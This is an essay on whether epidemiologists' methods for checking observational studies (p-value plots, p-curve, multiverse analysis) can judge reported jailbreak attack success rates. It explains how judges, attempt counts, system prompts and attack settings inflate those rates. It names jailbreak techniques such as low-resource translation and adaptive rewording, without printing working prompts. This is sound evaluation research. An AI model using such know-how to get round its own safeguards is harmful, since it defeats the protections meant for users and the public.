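# Can the methods used to check observational studies judge reports of AI red-teaming and jailbreak success rates?

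## The question and the two kinds of study it compares

Researchers who test the safeguards of AI models usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtained an answer that a judge counted as harmful. Developers and academics cite these rates when they compare models, defend a new safeguard or rank attacks. The studies differ greatly in design, and readers have little basis for deciding which to believe. Epidemiologists, who study disease in populations, have faced a similar problem for longer, and critics of their non-experimental research have developed methods for judging whether the individual studies behind a combined result deserve trust. Whether those methods also work on published AI red-teaming results depends on how alike the two kinds of study are.

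### A heart attack study and a jailbreak study

In 2001 Peters, Dockery and colleagues published a study of people in the Boston area who had suffered heart attacks. They compared air pollution readings from when each patient's symptoms began with readings from control periods. They focused on PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across that come from car engines, power plants and other combustion. According to *Increases in Particulate Matter Trigger Heart Attacks*, a summary by the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, the risk of a heart attack was about 1.5 times higher when PM2.5 had been high for the previous two hours, and about 1.7 times higher when it had been high for the previous 24 hours.

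The other case comes from *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026), which tested a jailbreak on Mistral-7B, a small language model whose weights anyone can download. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to comply with requests that its developer trained it to refuse. The jailbreak's most successful version worked on 81 of 100 harmful requests, which would be reported in a headline as 80%.

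A risk ratio of 1.5 from an observational study and a success rate of 80% from a red-teaming report both depend on a series of choices that the researchers made before they had a result, though both look like measurements of the world.

### Observational studies and what can go wrong with them

In an observational study, researchers record what happens to people without deciding who receives the exposure. For example, in a study of air pollution and heart attacks in Boston, researchers did not randomly assign residents to clean or dirty air, so something else that varies with pollution, such as the weather, might explain the heart attacks.

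Rich, Kipen and colleagues (2010), in *Triggering of Transmural Infarctions, but Not Nontransmural Infarctions, by Ambient Fine Particles*, dealt with part of this problem by using each patient as his or her own control. They studied 5,864 New Jersey adults admitted to hospital with a first heart attack between 2004 and 2006. They compared PM2.5 in the 24 hours before each patient arrived with PM2.5 at the same hour on the same weekday in other weeks of that month. Stable traits such as age and long-term smoking cancel out in this comparison, but weather does not, so they adjusted for it in the statistical model. They found no association between PM2.5 and heart attacks as a whole, either on the preceding day or in any of six earlier 24-hour windows. But the odds of a transmural infarction, which damages the full thickness of the heart wall, were 10% higher for each rise of 10.8 micrograms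 per cubic metre in PM2.5 on the preceding day.

Rich and colleagues reported the null results next to the positive one, and one of their stated aims was to compare the two types of infarction. Still, their study shows how many places there are to look for a result: seven time windows, two types of infarction, and subgroups by age, sex, race, season and other illnesses. Analytic flexibility is a researcher's freedom to choose among many defensible analyses like these and report the most favourable.

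A meta-analysis combines an estimate from each of several studies of the same question into a single estimate. Those studies are called its base studies. Mustafic, Jabre and colleagues (2012), in *Main air pollutants and myocardial infarction*, screened 117 studies in detail and kept 34, including the Boston and New Jersey studies. Their pooled estimate for PM2.5 was a relative risk of 1.025, meaning a 2.5% higher risk of heart attack for each additional 10 micrograms per cubic metre. They found statistically significant increases in risk for all the main pollutants except ozone.

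By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability, if there were no real effect, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. When there is no real effect, a single test therefore has a 5% chance of a significant result. With 20 independent tests and no real effect in any of them, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

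Running the 20 tests and publishing only the one that worked is p-hacking, which *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes as adjusting the choices in an analysis until the test comes out significant. The paper's example is Brian Wansink's Food and Brand Lab at Cornell University, which for over a decade produced popular findings about eating, such as that larger plates make people overeat. Investigators found that the lab had often split and reanalysed its data until something significant appeared. Journals retracted eighteen of its papers, and Wansink resigned. P-hacking can also be unintentional, and readers of the final paper usually cannot detect it. The standard remedy is preregistration, in which researchers commit to their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data.

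Publication bias occurs at a later stage, when journals prefer positive findings and researchers leave negative ones unpublished. The published studies of a question are therefore a skewed sample of all those carried out. Young and Kindzierski (2019) put the ratio of positive to negative published studies at about ten to one in *Evaluation of a meta-analysis of air quality and heart attacks*.

Both practices feature in most explanations of the replication crisis, the discovery, mainly since about 2010, that many published findings in psychology, medicine and other fields do not recur when other researchers repeat the work. Young and Kindzierski cite an earlier count by Young and a co-author, in which randomised trials confirmed none of 52 claims from observational studies. The count draws on twelve trial reports, a small base for judging a whole discipline, and comes from one of the discipline's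 critics, but it does explain why those critics began examining the base studies.

### Red teaming, jailbreaks and prompt injection

In AI, red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. For much of its history it was qualitative. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) points out that a red team often wants only to show that a weakness exists, and one transcript in which the model explains something it should not is enough for that. Increasingly, however, red teams report the percentage of attacks that succeed, and others use these percentages to claim that one model is safer than another.

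Researchers report attack success rates (ASRs) for both jailbreaks and prompt injections, but success means something different in each. In a jailbreak, the person typing wants a harmful answer and looks for a way around the model's refusal. The attack succeeds if the model gives that answer. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read while working for somebody else, such as a web page or an email. The attack succeeds if the model follows those instructions.

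### How researchers arrive at one attack success rate

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three open-weight models. Their experiment makes the steps easy to follow.

They began with 50 goal prompts from AdvBench, a public collection. Goal prompts are the plain harmful requests that an attack then rewrites or wraps. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, report that the common collections hold 100 to 500 prompts and that some researchers use as few as 40 of them. Sets this small leave a wide margin for chance. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 42% to 58%, and that interval doesn't account for whether the prompts resemble what real attackers want.

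The next step is the attack, which turns each goal prompt into one or more attack prompts. It might translate the request, set it inside a story, or have a second model revise the wording after every refusal. Most attacks have their own settings, such as how many rounds of revision to allow.

The attack prompts go to a target, meaning the model together with its settings and safeguards. The settings include the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and comes before the conversation, and the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is. Details that look trivial can change the result. Beyer and colleagues ran one well-known attack on the same Llama model under several configurations that a competent researcher might have chosen. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt and fell to 47% without one.

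A model's responses vary randomly, so it may refuse a request once and comply with it a minute later. Researchers must therefore decide how many attempts to allow for each goal prompt. An attack with more attempts has more chances to succeed. In the main experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, some attacks got a single response per goal, while one could get up to 25.

A judge then decides which responses count as successes. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model, and here the experiment gave its most striking result. Nguyen and colleagues had three judges assess an attack that translates requests into languages for which models have seen little text:

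| Judge | Successes out of 150 | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule: success if the response contains no stock refusal phrase | 144 | 96.0% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences between answers | 94 | 62.7% |
| Language model that scores whether the answer is specific and convincing | 4 | 2.7% |

Nguyen and colleagues read the final responses from one of the three targets and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. The keyword rule counts such a response as a success because it contains no refusal, even though it gives the attacker nothing. These translations account for much of the gap on that target, but Nguyen and colleagues say they would need independent labels for individual responses to know whether the strictest judge was right about the rest. A language model used as a judge can also label the same response differently from one run to the next. When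 Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of the usual one, the ASRs in their experiments dropped by 12 to 24 percentage points.

The last step is aggregation, in which the researchers turn a pile of yes-or-no verdicts into one number. Usually they count goal prompts:

ASR = (goal prompts with at least one response judged successful) ÷ (all goal prompts)

Attack success rate (ASR) can be calculated by goal prompt or by attempt. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) divides confirmed jailbreaks by total attempts, and counts a jailbreak as confirmed only if at least four of five judges agree. If a team makes ten attempts on each of ten goal prompts and succeeds once on each, its ASR is 100% if calculated by goal prompt but 10% if calculated by attempt.

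The 80% in the opening example is the share of 100 goal prompts from HarmBench, another public collection, for which one classifier labeled the jailbreak a success. The figure applies to one setting of one jailbreak, tested against one version of Mistral-7B.

### The argument for transfer

The case for applying the epidemiologists' methods to numbers like this one has four premises:

1. Pooled success rates are only as good as their base studies.
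2. Choosing attacks and tuning prompts resembles analytic flexibility.
3. The existing methods detect the effects of such flexibility.
4. The thing measured stays still while researchers measure it.

If all four hold, a critic could examine a set of jailbreak papers much as Young and Kindzierski examined the 34 heart attack studies.

Premise 1 is the least contentious. A meta-analysis assumes that each base study gives a fair estimate, and averaging will not remove an error that the studies share. Jailbreak researchers also rely on one another's numbers, even without formally pooling them, because new papers often use the published attack success rate of an older attack as the baseline to beat. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly et al., 2024) suggests that inventors of jailbreaks substantially exaggerate their effectiveness, perhaps more often than not.

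The jailbreak that reached 81% is good evidence for premise 2. Maple and colleagues had tried it in 36 settings, and the average across them was 16%. Publishing only the best setting would look a lot like p-hacking, where a researcher reports the one significant test out of many. Thomas and colleagues explicitly make this comparison for research that uses language models to label data, where a researcher can reword the prompt or adjust the temperature until the labels support the hypothesis. But a real attacker can also try 36 settings and keep the best. If the question is what such an attacker could achieve, reporting the best setting may be the correct procedure, and the resemblance to p-hacking would then be superficial.

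Premise 3 concerns the tools. Young and Kindzierski estimated how many analyses the researchers could have run in each base study, plotted the p-values the studies reported, and concluded that the pooled result on air pollution was unreliable. Even in epidemiology, it is disputable how far these tools can distinguish p-hacking from other causes. In jailbreak research, there may also be no p-values to plot because, as Beyer and colleagues observe, papers rarely report any statistical uncertainty.

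The strongest objection is to premise 4. A developer who learns of a jailbreak can change the model, perhaps before the test is over, whereas the effect of fine particles on the heart did not change when Peters and colleagues published their paper. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) illustrates the structured argument a developer might make that its safeguards suffice. The developer in its example patches newly found weaknesses every 24 hours during the red-team evaluation, or sooner if a red-teamer gets a set number of harmful requests through.

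Attackers also adjust to a model's defences. A static attack set is a fixed list of prompts that testers reuse unchanged against every target. It may give a very different picture of a model's safety from an adaptive attack, which its designers adjust to the particular defence they face. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, a static method of disguising requests succeeded in 17 of 46,956 attempts on Fable 5, or 0.04%. That figure is weak evidence of how often an attacker who studied Fable 5's refusals and changed tactics would succeed.

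The critics use their methods to find errors in estimates of a quantity they assume is fixed. If a second team repeats a heart attack study and finds no effect, they suspect that the first study was wrong or that the two populations differed. If a jailbreak result can't be reproduced, the first team may have exaggerated, or it may have been entirely right about a model that its developer has since repaired.

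## Methods for judging observational base studies, and how well they work there

The statistician S. Stanley Young and the public health researcher Warren Kindzierski count the possible analyses to argue that the researchers behind a meta-analysis could have p-hacked. They then plot the p-values to argue that some of those researchers did.

### Counting the possible analyses

Young and Kindzierski read the 34 papers behind the heart attack meta-analysis and counted four things in each. Outcomes are the health events that a study looked at, such as heart attacks or heart failure. Predictors are the exposures, usually several pollutants. Lags are the delays between exposure and event, for example pollution on the same day or two days earlier. Covariates are other variables that a researcher can adjust for, such as temperature or age. With c standing for the number of covariates, they then calculated:

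search space = outcomes × predictors × lags × 2ᶜ

The search space is an estimate of how many different analyses the study's researchers could have run. Each covariate can be included in the statistical model or left out, so each additional covariate doubles the number of possible models.

For example, in a 2005 study by Sullivan and colleagues on fine particles and the onset of heart attacks, Young and Kindzierski counted four outcomes, four predictors and three lags, which makes 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 questions. They also counted eight covariates, each of which could be included or left out, so the researchers could have answered each question with any of 2⁸ = 256 models. The search space is therefore 48 × 256 = 12,288, which is also the median for all 34 studies. The middle half of the studies fell between 2,496 and 58,368, and the extremes were 240 and about 4.6 million. None of the 34 teams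 adjusted its results for the number of tests.

If pollution had no effect and the 12,288 tests were independent, about 614 would be significant by chance, but the tests are far from independent. Two models that differ by one covariate use the same patients and pollution readings, so they will usually give similar answers. In *Problems in using p-curve analysis and text-mining*, Bishop and Thompson (2016) simulated researchers who measured several outcomes, none with a real effect, and reported only a significant one. About 40% of the simulated studies had a false positive to report when the outcomes were uncorrelated, compared with only about 12% when the outcomes were strongly correlated, at 0.8.

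Young and Kindzierski call their figure a lower bound, because researchers can also average pollution over different periods or take its logarithm. But their formula also counts many models that no competent epidemiologist would defend, such as one that ignores the weather.

The count also depends on who does it. Young, Acharjee and Das (2019), in *The reliability of an environmental epidemiology meta-analysis, a case study*, applied the same formula to 14 studies from a different meta-analysis, some of which Young and Kindzierski also counted. For the 2001 Boston study by Peters and colleagues, they found five covariates and a search space of 448. Young and Kindzierski found eleven covariates in the same paper and a search space of 32,768, 73 times as large. For the Sullivan study, the two counts are 49,152 and 12,288. Both papers acknowledge that covariates are hard to pin down because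 researchers may mention them anywhere in the text. The number of outcomes is also uncertain. Young and Kindzierski gave the New Jersey study one outcome, although Rich and colleagues analysed two types of infarction separately. Counting both would double its search space from 15,360 to 30,720.

So the exact numbers mean little, but it is harder to dispute that they are large. They are large in other fields too. In *Standard meta-analysis methods are not robust*, Young and Kindzierski (2021) found a median count of 20,736 in a random sample of 15 studies on red and processed meat.

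### Opportunity and use

In the 2021 paper, Young and Kindzierski rightly say that a large search space gives researchers "considerable opportunity for p-hacking". They go further and argue that claims from studies with large search spaces are unreliable until the researchers correct for all the questions they could have asked.

The number of possible analyses doesn't show whether a published p-value is misleading. Two teams with identical data could have the same analyses available to them. If one team writes down a single analysis in advance, runs it and publishes the result, while the other runs several thousand and publishes the best, only the second team's p-value is misleading. To tell the two cases apart, a reader would need to know how each team chose its analysis.

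The formula also penalises careful work. Observational researchers measure covariates to rule out other explanations for their results. A team that records humidity as well as temperature can deal with one more rival explanation, but its search space doubles.

A rough check of the tables in the 2019 paper by Young and Kindzierski shows that studies with larger search spaces reported a smaller share of significant results, the opposite of what one might expect if researchers had exploited their freedom. The 15 studies with search spaces below the median contributed 50 p-values, of which 24 (48%) are below 0.05. The 16 studies above the median contributed 45, of which 15 (33%) are below 0.05. The study with the largest search space, 4.6 million, contributed a single p-value of 0.3.

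This means that the counts don't help identify the studies with suspicious results. It doesn't clear any of the studies, because p-values from the same study are related to one another, the studies differ in size, and a determined researcher could probably find something significant among even 240 analyses.

A search-space count is still useful as a reason to ask questions. If researchers could have run 12,288 analyses and don't explain why they reported the one they did, readers have good grounds for not taking its p-value at face value.

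### The p-value plot

Young and Kindzierski's second method provides their evidence that researchers used the opportunity. For a given pollutant, they take one p-value from each study, rank the p-values from smallest to largest, and plot each against its rank. They adapted the plot from a 1982 paper by the statisticians Schweder and Spjøtvoll.

If the pollutant has no effect and every team ran one planned test, they expect the p-values to be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The points then rise in a straight line, which they call a 45-degree line. If the pollutant has the same real effect everywhere, they expect most p-values to be below 0.05 and the line to be shallow. The plot can also look like a hockey stick, with a flat blade of small p-values on the left and a handle that climbs steeply on the right. They take this shape as a sign that the studies are a mixture, in which some found an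 effect and others found none.

For PM2.5, Young and Kindzierski list 13 p-values: 0.001, 0.001, 0.002, 0.009, 0.02, 0.04, 0.04, 0.07, 0.21, 0.24, 0.25, 0.38 and 0.66. If PM2.5 had no effect and the published studies were a fair sample, the middle value would be near 0.5. It is 0.04, so chance alone is a poor explanation. But the last five values climb as chance results would. Young and Kindzierski saw a hockey stick in this plot and in those for the other five pollutants.

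A hockey stick in a p-value plot could have many causes. Young and Kindzierski considered whether the effect might depend on geography, an unmeasured covariate or study size. They preferred p-hacking as the simplest explanation, partly because they had seen the same shape in many other fields. They also pointed to large studies that found no effect, including one by Milojevic and colleagues that used data on more than 400,000 heart attacks in England and Wales. Large null studies are good evidence against an effect, but that evidence doesn't depend on the p-value plot. The shape may recur across fields because p-hacking is widespread, or because the shape easily arises without it.

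### Hicks's simulation

The philosopher of science Daniel Hicks (2022) tested the second possibility in *The P value plot does not provide evidence against air pollution hazards*. Hicks simulated meta-analyses in which the true effect was known and every study was conducted honestly, then checked how often the supposedly suspicious patterns appeared.

Each run of the simulation contained 20 studies, each of which compared the means of two samples of 26 with a t-test. Hicks ran seven conditions 500 times each. In six of them, all the studies had the same true effect, which was zero, very small, small, moderate, large or very large. In the seventh, each study had an even chance of having no true effect or a large one, which is the kind of mixture that a hockey stick is supposed to reveal.

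The hockey stick appeared in every example that Hicks plotted for the moderate and large effects, even though the studies in each example all had the same true effect. This happened because of statistical power, the probability that a study will get a significant result when the effect is real. With a moderate effect, Hicks's studies had 42% power, so on average about eight of the 20 had p-values below 0.05 and formed the blade, while the other twelve formed the handle. Young and Kindzierski had expected a uniform real effect to produce a straight, shallow line, which is roughly what happens when power is very high, but not when it is moderate.

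Young and co-authors had also treated gaps in the plot, where the p-values jump, as a sign of p-hacking or publication bias. Hicks counted a plot as having a gap if two neighbouring p-values differed by more than 0.125. Most plots had a gap, except in the conditions with large and very large effects.

The straight line did a little better. Hicks found that it can be evidence of no effect, but only if the analyst sets in advance how far the slope may differ from the ideal and uses a suitable test. Young and his co-authors appear to have judged their slopes by eye. Even with a suitable test and a limit set in advance, the method can't rule out very small effects, which are the ones at issue. By Hicks's rough conversion, a 5% increase in risk corresponds to a standardised effect of about 0.03, while a "small" effect in the simulation was 0.2.

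Hicks drew on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, which is one that would probably have given a different result had the claim been false. In their slides *Air Quality and Health Effects*, Young, Kindzierski and Randall call the count and the plot severe tests. But if honest studies with a single true effect routinely produce hockey sticks and gaps, the plot isn't a severe test of whether researchers p-hacked.

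The simulation has an important limit, which is that Hicks never simulated p-hacking. It measures the false alarm rate but not the detection rate, so it can't show how often the plot would catch researchers who did p-hack. To judge how much a gap should change a reader's mind, one needs both:

odds of p-hacking after seeing a gap = odds before × (probability of a gap with p-hacking ÷ probability of a gap without it)

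Hicks supplies only the denominator, the probability of a gap without p-hacking, which was above 0.25 in every condition except the very large effect. In the other conditions, seeing a gap would multiply the odds of p-hacking by less than four, even if p-hacking always produced one. Where most plots without p-hacking had a gap, seeing one would multiply the odds by less than two. Hicks concludes that the plot is incapable of providing evidence of p-hacking. That is slightly too strong, because a factor of two would be weak evidence, but nobody has shown that the plot provides even that much.

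Young and Kindzierski had run their own simulation in *Supplemental Information for meta-analysis evaluation* (2018). They generated ten sets of 15 p-values with no real effect and no p-hacking, and plotted them to show how much such plots can vary by chance alone. They warned that people easily see patterns in them after the fact, including hockey sticks and gaps. But they didn't simulate real effects, which produce most of the false alarms in Hicks's study.

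Young does not appear to have published a reply to the simulation. Hicks's commentary *Young's P-Value Plot as an Agnogenic Technique* (2022) mentions two emails in which Young disagreed, politely but without specifics, with an earlier Hicks paper. Later papers mostly use the plot as before. *Reproducibility of health claims in meta-analysis studies of COVID quarantine (stay-at-home) orders* (2023) still treats a two-part line as a sign that the overall claim lacks support. *Statistical reliability of meta-analysis research claims for gas stove cooking-childhood respiratory health* (2023) specifies that the 45-degree line applies to a "properly scaled" plot, which addresses one of Hicks's smaller complaints, that the angle means nothing when one axis shows ranks and the other shows probabilities.

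The same commentary calls the plot a technique for manufacturing doubt and notes that at least three of Young's papers acknowledge funding from the American Petroleum Institute. The funding is a good reason to check the method carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the method works, which the simulation tests directly.

Young and Kindzierski could still defend the plot with their argument that many of the null studies had narrow confidence intervals and therefore high power. If so, low power can't explain the handle of the hockey stick, and the studies probably did differ in what they found. But the meta-analysis had already reported such differences. Its I² statistic, which estimates the share of variation between studies that goes beyond chance, ranged from 51% for PM2.5 to 93% for carbon monoxide. The plot adds little to those figures, and neither the plot nor I² can show that p-hacking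 caused the differences.

### P-curve and its critics

Young and Kindzierski cite p-curve in support of their approach, but it is a different method. The psychologists Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons introduced it in 2014 for fields where journals rarely publish null results. Since the missing results can't be recovered, p-curve uses only the distribution of the significant p-values, those below 0.05.

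If there is no real effect and no p-hacking, the significant p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. If there is a real effect, they should cluster near zero. If there is no effect but researchers have p-hacked their results to reach significance, the p-values may pile up just below 0.05. The user must pick one p-value per study that tests the study's main hypothesis. Data Colada, a research methods blog by Simonsohn and his colleagues, warns that most p-values in a paper are irrelevant to what the researchers wanted to show, and that including them all would underestimate p-hacking.

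The current version of the main test divides each significant p-value by 0.05, which stretches the range to run from 0 to 1. It then converts each result to a z-score, adds up the z-scores and divides by the square root of their number:

Z = (1/√K) × Σ Φ⁻¹(pᵢ / 0.05)

Here K is the number of significant p-values and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a z-score. A strongly negative Z means the p-values are smaller than they would be if no study had found a real effect. The inventors then say the set has evidential value, meaning that selective reporting alone is unlikely to explain it.

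Seven of the 13 PM2.5 p-values above are below 0.05. Putting them into the formula gives Z = −2.02, or a p-value of about 0.02. A second version of the test, which uses only p-values below 0.025, gives almost the same result. By p-curve's standard, the PM2.5 studies do have evidential value, although Young and Kindzierski saw signs of p-hacking in the same numbers.

This result doesn't show that the air pollution studies are right, because p-curve can't detect confounding. Suppose cold weather raises both pollution and heart attacks, and researchers fail to adjust for it. They will find an association between pollution and heart attacks, and their p-values will cluster near zero just as they would if pollution were the cause. P-curve comes from experimental psychology, where random assignment guards against this problem.

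P-curve can also miss p-hacking altogether. Bishop and Thompson simulated p-hacking by researchers who measured three or eight outcomes and reported only a significant one, with 100,000 runs per condition. The p-values piled up towards 0.05 when the outcomes were correlated, but when the outcomes were uncorrelated the curve was flat, as it would be for honest studies of a non-existent effect. Readers could still see from a flat curve that the findings lack support, but they couldn't tell that anyone had p-hacked. If the set also contained some real effects, the curve could look like one from sound research.

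The most thorough critique of p-curve so far concerns its mathematics. In *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, Morey and Davis-Stober (2025) first argue that users tend to conclude much more from a positive result than it shows. The test's null hypothesis is that none of the studies has a real effect, so rejecting it shows only that at least one does. In a set of 50 studies, one sound study could be responsible for the result. Morey and Davis-Stober reviewed papers that had used the method and found that 84% of the p-curves were positive.

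They also show that the test is extremely sensitive near the cutoff. In their example, three studies have z-scores of 4, 3.4 and 1.964, and p-curve gives a significant p-value of 0.048. Rounding the third score to 1.96 changes that p-value to 0.198. This happens because the conversion to z-scores turns a p-value just below 0.05 into an arbitrarily large number, which can cancel out any amount of evidence from the other studies.

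For a related reason, stronger evidence can produce a weaker result. The full procedure combines a test of p-values below 0.05 with a test of those below 0.025. When one study's p-value falls from just above 0.025 to just below it, that study joins the second test as its weakest evidence and can make the overall result null. Morey and Davis-Stober also prove that when studies differ in power, p-curve's estimate of their average power can remain wrong however many studies it includes. In one example, the estimate is 87% and the true figure is 66%. They recommend that researchers stop using the tests in their current form.

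Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in practice*, largely accepts that p-curve has these properties but argues that they matter little in practice because the critics' examples are unrealistic. In Simonsohn's simulations of about ten studies each, lowering every p-value by 0.001 weakened the overall result in between 0.2% and 2.8% of cases. Adding one p-value of 0.04988 reduced the test's power by at most 5%, and a study with 35% power has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of producing a p-value that close to the cutoff. The p-curve app also shows how the result changes when the user drops the most extreme values. Simonsohn attributes the bias in the power estimate to a few studies with very high power, not to variation as such.

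Replication Index's *How Bad is P-Curve Really and Why Should We Care?* (2025) rejects that last defence. In it, the developers of z-curve, a rival method, report that p-curve has a large bias when studies vary a lot, and they recommend z-curve instead.

Simonsohn makes a fair case that the worst examples are rare. But the simulations in the reply use honest studies, mostly with equal power, while people use p-curve when they suspect that the studies are dishonest and differ from one another. The reply also doesn't address the objection about what a positive result means. However well the test works, a positive result shows only that at least one study in the set found something.

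The statistician Andrew Gelman, in a blog post also titled *On the poor statistical properties of the P-curve meta-analytic procedure*, agrees with the critics on the statistics but still finds p-curve useful for illustrating how selective reporting affects a literature. He would not declare a problem because a p-curve test was significant, or declare a literature sound because the test was not significant. Morey, replying in the same post, doesn't object to looking at distributions of p-values as long as people are humble about their conclusions. A set of p-values can give readers a reason to look more closely at the studies, but readers can't reliably determine from any of these tests whether the researchers p-hacked.

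### Multiverse analysis and other methods

Multiverse analysis, which Gelman developed with Sara Steegen, Francis Tuerlinckx and Wolf Vanpaemel, tests whether the choice between possible analyses affected the result, which a search-space count cannot show. The researcher lists every defensible way of analysing the data, runs them all and reports the full range of results. For the Sullivan study, this could mean running the 12,288 models, or the sensible ones among them, and counting how many show a higher risk. If nearly all of them agree, the choice of model hardly matters. If only a handful show an effect and the researchers published one of those, readers should be worried, whatever the researchers' intentions.

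Multiverse analysis usually requires the original data, whereas a critic can do a count or a p-value plot from published papers alone. Its results also depend on which models are included. Adding many models that omit weather could make a sound result look fragile, while testing too narrow a set could hide real fragility. Gelman regards multiverse analysis, like p-curve, as mainly a rhetorical tool for showing what can go wrong when researchers pick out a single analysis.

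In red teaming, the data problem is often easier to solve, because a tester can rerun an attack under different settings with modest resources. The 36 jailbreak settings that Maple and colleagues tried amount to a small multiverse analysis, and the wide gap between the best setting and the average is the kind of result such an analysis is meant to reveal.

Epidemiologists and other researchers have several more ways to check a study or a group of studies. Each works only if a particular assumption holds:

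| Method | Question it asks | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Funnel plot, which sets each study's result against its precision | Are small studies with weak or null results missing from the literature? | Without publication bias, small and large studies would scatter evenly around the same effect. |
| Heterogeneity statistics, such as I² | Do the results differ by more than chance would explain? | The studies estimate comparable quantities and report their own uncertainty correctly. |
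| Multiverse analysis | Does the finding hold up under other defensible analyses? | The list includes the reasonable analyses and leaves out the bad ones. |
| Negative controls | Does the study find an effect where there is none? | The true effect really is zero, and the same errors affect the control and the main comparison. |
| Risk-of-bias tools, which are structured checklists | Did the study's design or conduct make a wrong answer likely? | The checklist covers the flaws that matter, and the paper reports enough for assessors to spot them. |
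| Preregistration | Did the researchers choose their analysis before seeing the results? | The plan is specific, and the researchers wrote it before looking at the data and then followed it. |

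## What an attack success rate estimates

Most of the methods above check whether a study has estimated some quantity correctly, so a critic first needs to know what the quantity is. For the heart attack studies the answer is fairly clear: the change in risk for each additional 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre. For a red-teaming report it often isn't, because people cite the same kind of percentage in support of four different claims:

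1. A break exists, meaning that some attack can get a harmful answer out of the target.
2. Breaks occur at a certain rate.
3. One attack works better than another, or one system is safer than another.
4. No break is likely.

A report can be strong evidence for one of these claims and almost no evidence for the others.

### Showing that a break exists

As in traditional red teaming, one transcript is enough to support this claim if the answer really is harmful and the attack works again when somebody repeats it. The number of earlier failed attempts doesn't matter.

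In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, measures the strength of red-teaming evidence with a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of a result if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. As with the gaps in the p-value plot, multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. Kaur compares the hypothesis that some attack can make a model produce a certain harmful output with the hypothesis that no attack can. If the testing procedure wrongly reports a success 1% of the time, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that some attack can by about 100. A test in which no attack succeeds leaves the odds almost unchanged, because a model that produces the output only rarely would probably have given the same result.

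### The quantity behind a rate

Chouldechova and colleagues use a hypothetical clinical trial to explain what a rate estimates. After three years, 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive, compared with 40% of those on the standard one. These percentages describe the people in the trial, but doctors want to know about future patients. The 65% is an estimate of the survival rate among all the patients who might receive the treatment. That rate is the estimand, the quantity the researchers are trying to learn.

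An ASR is an estimate too, but red teams often leave its estimand vague. Chouldechova and colleagues propose that a team define it with a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

- a success criterion, s, which gives the correct verdict on whether a response is harmful
- a goal distribution, D, which describes the harmful requests of interest and how common each one is
- conditions, C, which cover the attacker's access, resources and information.

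The estimand is then the probability that an attack achieves a randomly drawn goal:

α = P(s(response, goal) = 1), for goals drawn from D and attacks run under C

Red teams can't usually observe s or D directly, so they use a judge in place of the correct verdict and a list of goal prompts in place of the full range of harmful requests. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore say that two ASRs are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence: it must make sense to compare the estimands. Medical researchers wouldn't compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another, however large the trials. The second is measurement validity: each ASR must accurately measure its own estimand. A precise definition doesn't guarantee a useful result. A team could define a harmful response as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure that perfectly, but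 learn nothing about safety.

Epidemiologists can usually name their population and draw patients from it, but nobody has a register of harmful requests. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is unsurprising, since most people who use chatbots aren't attacking them. A large public collection of real attack traffic would make a better comparison, but Kaur knows of none. Until one exists, most published ASRs estimate how an attack performs on a particular list of prompts.

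### One attempt or many

Even with a fixed list of goals and a perfect judge, researchers can calculate several different rates from the same attack. The table below adapts a longer list by Chouldechova and colleagues and adds a stricter rate.

| Estimand | When a goal counts as a success | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot rate | A single attempt succeeds | How often does one try work? |
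| Best-of-K rate | At least one of K attempts succeeds | How often does an attacker with K tries get through? |
| All-of-K rate | Every one of K attempts succeeds | How often can an attacker rely on the attack? |
| Best template, same goals | The template that did best on these goals succeeds | Which template did best in this test? |
| Best template, new goals | A template chosen on other goals succeeds | How well will a known template work on a new request? |

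Names don't reliably distinguish them. Some papers use "Top-1" for a best-of-K rate, while others use it for the rate of the best template.

If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability that all K attempts fail is (1 − p)ᴷ. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

best-of-K = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is 1%. Making 90 attempts raises the chance of at least one success to about 60% without improving the attack.

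The all-of-K rate for the same goal is pᴷ. With p = 50% and ten attempts, the best-of-K rate is 99.9% and the all-of-K rate is 0.1%. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) prefer to count a jailbreak only if it succeeds every time, partly because a dependable jailbreak is more dangerous than a lucky one. The right measure depends on the harm. Someone who wants one set of dangerous instructions needs only one success, but someone running an automated fraud needs the jailbreak to keep working.

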